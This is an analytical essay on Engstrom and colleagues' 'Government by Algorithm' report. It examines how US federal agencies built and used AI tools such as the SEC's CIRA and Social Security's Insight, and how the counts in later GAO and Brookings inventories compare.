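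Engstrom and colleagues write in their executive summary that the 53% "underscores the critical importance" of building capacity inside agencies. That does not follow, because the count shows only where tools came from, not whether the in-house ones worked better, cost less or complied more closely with the law. The team recorded both the developer and the sophistication of each use case and could at least have compared the two, but it published no such comparison. In the policy brief, Engstrom and colleagues go further and credit "public-spirited technologists" with many of the most compelling tools, a judgment of quality that the count cannot support.

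Engstrom and colleagues' separate arguments for in-house expertise are much stronger. Outside engineers may not understand the law well enough to turn it into code, and some of their choices in doing so are policy choices that a court could review. Enforcement tools also need constant updating as investigators discover new kinds of wrongdoing. When a task involves a lot of discretion, agencies have trouble monitoring a contractor's work, which makes it easier for the contractor to cut corners.

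Bloomberg Law reported that Customs and Border Protection could not find out why its scans of travelers' irises failed, because the contractor would not disclose proprietary information. The agency dropped iris scanning and switched to facial recognition, which also came from contractors. An agency with its own experts might still have faced a secretive supplier, but it would have been better able to demand access in the contract or test the system itself.

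Engstrom and colleagues think that upgrading computers and merging databases are suitable jobs for contractors, and they acknowledge that in-house work can strain agencies' budgets and make recruitment harder.

Money may also help explain which agencies appear in the counts. In a September 2020 review of the report for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Christopher Walker noted that most of the agencies experimenting with AI had substantial resources. Poorer agencies, among which he included those for immigration and veterans' affairs, did not seem to be doing much. If he is right, the in-house share partly reflects which agencies could afford to hire programmers. Agencies with less money might be more tempted to buy a ready-made product, or might be unable to buy anything.

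Walker offered this as an impression, and his examples are ambiguous. The immigration service had a chatbot, and Veterans Affairs had its tool for suicide risk. Well-funded agencies also tend to publish more about their work, so their tools would be easier to find in a web search. A simple first test would be to compare each agency's number of use cases with its budget and staff, but Engstrom and colleagues did not report doing this.

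## What the agencies themselves reported, in interviews and later inventories

A web search can find a tool that an agency has announced, but it rarely shows who uses the tool or whether it works. To find out, Engstrom and colleagues interviewed officials for seven chapters of case studies. Since December 2020, agencies have also had to list their own AI uses in public inventories. The people who supplied both kinds of evidence know the tools better than an outsider could, but they often have an interest in making them look good.

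### How the team chose its cases

The seven chapters cover the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the Social Security Administration, the Patent and Trademark Office, the Food and Drug Administration, the Federal Communications Commission together with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and the Postal Service. Engstrom and colleagues picked the cases to show a range of agencies, tasks and techniques, and favored uses that seemed "especially impactful or promising". Six of the eight agencies are also among the ten with the most use cases in the canvass. The chapters therefore describe some of the government's heaviest users and can't show how a typical agency was using AI.

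The team interviewed two Social Security officials in October 2018, a month before ACUS announced the project. It later spoke to others by phone, on site visits and at the NYU roundtable. Some agencies asked the team not to name their staff. The endnotes name a few people, such as Scott Bauguess, a former deputy chief economist at the SEC, but identify the SEC's current staff only by their office. Readers therefore can't tell whether an anonymous official had built the tool under discussion.

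### The SEC's search for suspect accounts

More than 7,000 companies file financial statements with the SEC, and a single filing can run to hundreds of pages. To decide which deserve a closer look, staff use the Corporate Issuer Risk Assessment (CIRA), a dashboard of about 200 measures. It includes a random forest that the SEC trained on past filings to predict which companies may be manipulating their reported earnings, using indicators such as restated accounts and past enforcement actions. Enforcement staff then weigh the results against other evidence and decide whether to pursue a company.

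Much of this was already public from Bauguess's 2017 speech on machine learning. From the interviews, Engstrom and colleagues added that, according to SEC staff, the CIRA model helps the agency use its enforcement resources better. They give no figures, and their endnote cites only an interview with Bauguess, who had left the SEC by then. He may well be right, but he had promoted this kind of work as a senior official there.

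The interviews revealed more about how investigators reacted to another SEC tool, which rates investment advisers as high, medium or low priority for investigation. Investigators could ignore the rating, and a "high risk" label alone often didn't persuade them. They wanted to know which part of an adviser's disclosures had triggered the rating and why. The developers therefore had to work on explaining their model's results before any court asked them to.

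SEC officials also said that when they tested a model for detecting insider trading on old data, it flagged all or nearly all of the proven cases. That result alone doesn't show that the model is accurate, because a model that flagged every trade would also catch every proven case. Judging it would also require knowing how many innocent traders it flagged. And because the proven cases are ones the SEC had managed to catch, the test provides little evidence of how well the model detects insider trading that the SEC missed. Engstrom and colleagues acknowledge that the SEC had not run the kind of random-sample check against human decisions that they recommend.

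### Social Security's Insight

The Social Security Administration received more than 2.5 million disability claims in 2016, and claimants took almost 700,000 to a hearing. Some of its judges granted benefits in over 90% of their cases and others in under 10%. Insight, a program that checks written decisions for errors, was one of the agency's attempts to make the results more consistent.

Insight first takes basic facts about the claim from the agency's case management system, then analyzes the text of the decision and raises any of more than 30 flags. A simple flag might mark a citation to a regulation that does not exist. A harder one compares what the claimant can physically do with the demands of a job listed in the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, a government catalog last updated in the late 1990s. Many flags combine hand-written rules with supervised learning. The canvass excluded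 rule-based systems, so some parts of Insight would not have counted as AI on their own.

The agency kept a flag only if it was more than 80% accurate. A single error can still cause Insight to raise several false flags, for instance when the software that reads scanned documents gets an impairment wrong.

The team also learned from the interviews how the agency came to build Insight. Gerald Ray, a senior official in its appeals office, was allowed to hire only attorneys, so he looked for attorneys who could program. One of them, Kurt Glaze, had spent years deciding cases and became Insight's main developer. "I developed the flags that I wanted to have available as an adjudicator," he told the team. A researcher working only from public documents could have recorded that Insight was built in-house, but would have had little chance of learning how the agency managed to build it.

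Interviews could also correct the written record. Another Social Security tool groups similar appeals so that staff can handle them together. A report for ACUS that Ray co-wrote described the tool as based on probit analysis, a type of regression. Engstrom and colleagues concluded from their interviews that the tool in use was more likely a form of unsupervised learning. A coder who relied on the published description would probably have recorded the wrong method.

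However, much of the evidence that these tools worked came from the people who had built or championed them. Ray reported that the grouping tool cut processing time by 12%. Engstrom and colleagues note that its use was voluntary, so more motivated staff may have adopted it. They cite their interview with Glaze for internal findings that Insight saved time. They also rely on him for the number of times staff had used it, which was 200,000 at the appeals level since August 2017 and about 70,000 at the hearing level since October 2018. They date the interview 24 October 2018, so the hearing-level figure almost certainly comes from a later conversation. Staff also had to use Insight for some hearing decisions, so the total is a poor measure of how much they liked it.

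*The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software* (2019), a more independent account by the agency's Office of the Inspector General (OIG), reports that the appeals office wanted Insight to improve quality, consistency and timeliness. Engstrom and colleagues report that 80% of respondents to the auditors' survey found the flags accurate, but only 30% thought that Insight improved processing time. The survey recorded opinions rather than measured processing times, and staff may not notice a small saving. The inspector general also recommended that the agency develop ways to measure whether Insight was meeting its goals, which suggests that neither Glaze nor his critics had good data.

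### The iris scans at the border

The endnotes to the chapter on Customs and Border Protection cite public documents, press reports and records that privacy groups had obtained through lawsuits, but no interviews with the agency's staff. One of these records, about a 2016 test of iris and face scanning, came from a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). EPIC (2017) announced the document's release that December, and EPIC (2019) reported a settlement of the case in May 2019. EPIC's *Report Reviews AI in Federal Agencies* (2020) noted that *Government by Algorithm* had drawn on the group's documents.

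The record was therefore online before the canvass began, but a search for the agency's name and "artificial intelligence" could easily have missed it because it was about iris and face scans.

CBP's *Southern Border Pedestrian Field Test Summary Report* describes how the agency tested the equipment at the Otay Mesa crossing on the Mexican border. The agency scanned foreign travelers' faces and irises at kiosks as they entered the United States, then scanned them again as they left and tried to match the images. It compared three arrangements: a lane where people kept walking, a lane where they paused to look at a camera, and kiosks.

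None of the technologies matched travelers at a satisfactory rate, mainly because the equipment too often failed to capture a usable image. Both face and iris scans had this problem, although face scans did better. Iris scans gave the most accurate matches once the equipment had captured an iris. CBP recommended that the agency keep following the technology.

The agency also wrote that it could not determine the specific cause of a failure in the iris system because the technology was proprietary. It blacked out some of the surrounding text, so it is hard to tell exactly what failed. The agency reported promising results at the kiosks and in the pause lane in the same passage, so the problem may have been mostly in the lane where people kept walking.

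Bloomberg Law overstates the contractor's part in the agency's switch to facial recognition when it attributes the switch to the contractor's secrecy. Engstrom and colleagues give two other reasons: the low capture rate for irises and the many face photographs the government already held. The field test supports both. Photographs from travel documents gave better matches than images taken at kiosks on entry, whereas an iris system would have needed a new collection of scans. The case is good evidence that proprietary technology can stop an agency from diagnosing a fault, but it is not good evidence that secrecy caused the switch.

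Without agency staff to interview, Engstrom and colleagues also could not establish whether the agency gave travelers risk scores or, if it did, whether the scores came from machine learning or hand-written rules. The agency denied giving travelers such scores, but documents from another lawsuit referred to "risk-scored" passenger information.

### The official inventories

In December 2020, ten months after the report's release, President Trump signed Executive Order 13960, which required agencies to inventory their current and planned uses of AI, except classified and sensitive ones. The timing alone does not show that the report led to the order. Congress wrote the requirement into law in December 2022. Agencies send their inventories to the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and publish a version. The Department of Defense is exempt.

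The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, checked the inventories for fiscal 2022. GAO's *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023) covers 23 large civilian agencies. Twenty reported a total of about 1,200 uses of AI, and three reported none. About 200 of the uses were in operation, and most of the rest were planned.

GAO found incomplete or inaccurate information in 15 of the 20 inventories. Some omitted required details, such as a project's stage. Two included tools that the agencies later decided were not AI. Agencies could have made the same kind of mistake in answering the questionnaire that the Stanford team tried and dropped.

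A second audit, GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), found that AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Uses of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content on request, rose from 32 to 282 and made up almost half of the increase. The auditors selected agencies that already reported some use of generative AI, so their AI use may have grown faster than the rest of the government's.

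New guidance issued between the two years also clarified what counted as research and development, and officials at NASA and the Department of Energy told GAO that this had reduced their totals. "Government by Algorithm" had struggled with the same boundary, which matters especially for NASA because it had one of the two highest totals in the 2022 inventories.

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, analyzed the most recent inventories in *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). It found that 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses in 2025, 69% more than in 2024. That implies a 2024 total of about 2,130. Another growth figure in circulation, 105%, implies a 2024 total of about 1,760. The two percentages are probably based on different versions of the 2024 inventory, one compiled before all the entries were in.

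The inventories have become longer but not much more informative. More than half of the 2025 entries give no details about who developed the tool. Agencies must also identify "high-impact" uses, which are the principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people, and report how they manage the risks. Brookings found that some of this information was missing for over 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation.

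Agencies decide for themselves which uses are high-impact, and the test has changed. Under the Biden administration, a tool had only to "significantly influence" an outcome. After the Trump administration narrowed the definition, agencies downgraded 32 uses, including nine in law enforcement at the Department of Justice. In September 2026, the Small Business Administration's inspector general told the agency to classify its high-impact uses better, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

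### Why 157 and 3,600 are not points on one curve

It would be a mistake to conclude that federal AI use grew 23-fold between 2019 and 2025, given the totals for the years in between. The 2023 and 2024 figures below are calculated from the growth that Brookings reports.

| Period | AI uses | Agencies with at least one | Who decided what to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to August 2019 | 157 | 64 of 142, counting bureaus separately | Stanford and NYU researchers |
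| Fiscal 2022 | about 1,200 | 20 of 23 | The agencies |
| 2023 | about 720 | 21 | The agencies |
| 2024 | about 2,130 | not given | The agencies |
| 2025 | more than 3,600 | 41 | The agencies |

Agencies are unlikely to have scrapped 40% of their AI projects between fiscal 2022 and 2023. A change in what the inventories included is a much better explanation for the drop. The two totals also come from different analysts, and GAO examined both the public inventories and the versions agencies sent to OMB. If changes in reporting alone can cause a drop that large, they could also account for a good part of the later rise. Brookings attributes some of the growth since 2023 to clearer instructions from OMB.

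The canvass and the inventories also count different things. Engstrom and colleagues applied one definition throughout, whereas each agency decides what belongs in its own inventory. GAO notes that definitions of AI vary. The guidance GAO cites defines a use case as a specific challenge or opportunity that AI may solve. An agency that gives all its staff a chatbot could reasonably list the chatbot once or list each of its uses separately.

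Agencies also now have to list tools they would never have announced in a press release, unless the tools are classified or sensitive. Some of the apparent growth must therefore be tools that existed in 2019 but that the researchers had no way of finding.

Comparing the same agencies at both dates removes one of these problems. The canvass found seven use cases at the Social Security Administration, and the percentages in Brookings imply about 33 in 2025. The corresponding counts for the Department of Justice are 16 and about 315. Justice may have adopted AI much faster, but it also has reasons to keep quiet about its law enforcement tools, so the early figure could easily have been far too low.

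Generative AI makes the comparison even harder. The public could not easily use such tools until late 2022, and in 2024 agencies used them, or planned to, mostly for internal work such as drafting and summarizing. The growth in generative AI is real, but it is weak evidence about the enforcement and adjudication tools that Engstrom and colleagues considered most important.

The two sources also differ on who builds the tools. The canvass attributed 53% of use cases to agency staff. In the 2025 inventories, contractors had at least a share in about 63% of the uses for which agencies gave details. The difference may reflect how far along the projects were rather than a move toward contractors since 2019. Brookings found that contractors had a part in 72% of projects in operation, while projects not yet in operation were evenly split between in-house and contracted work. About two-thirds of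 the use cases in the canvass were not fully deployed, which may have raised its in-house share.
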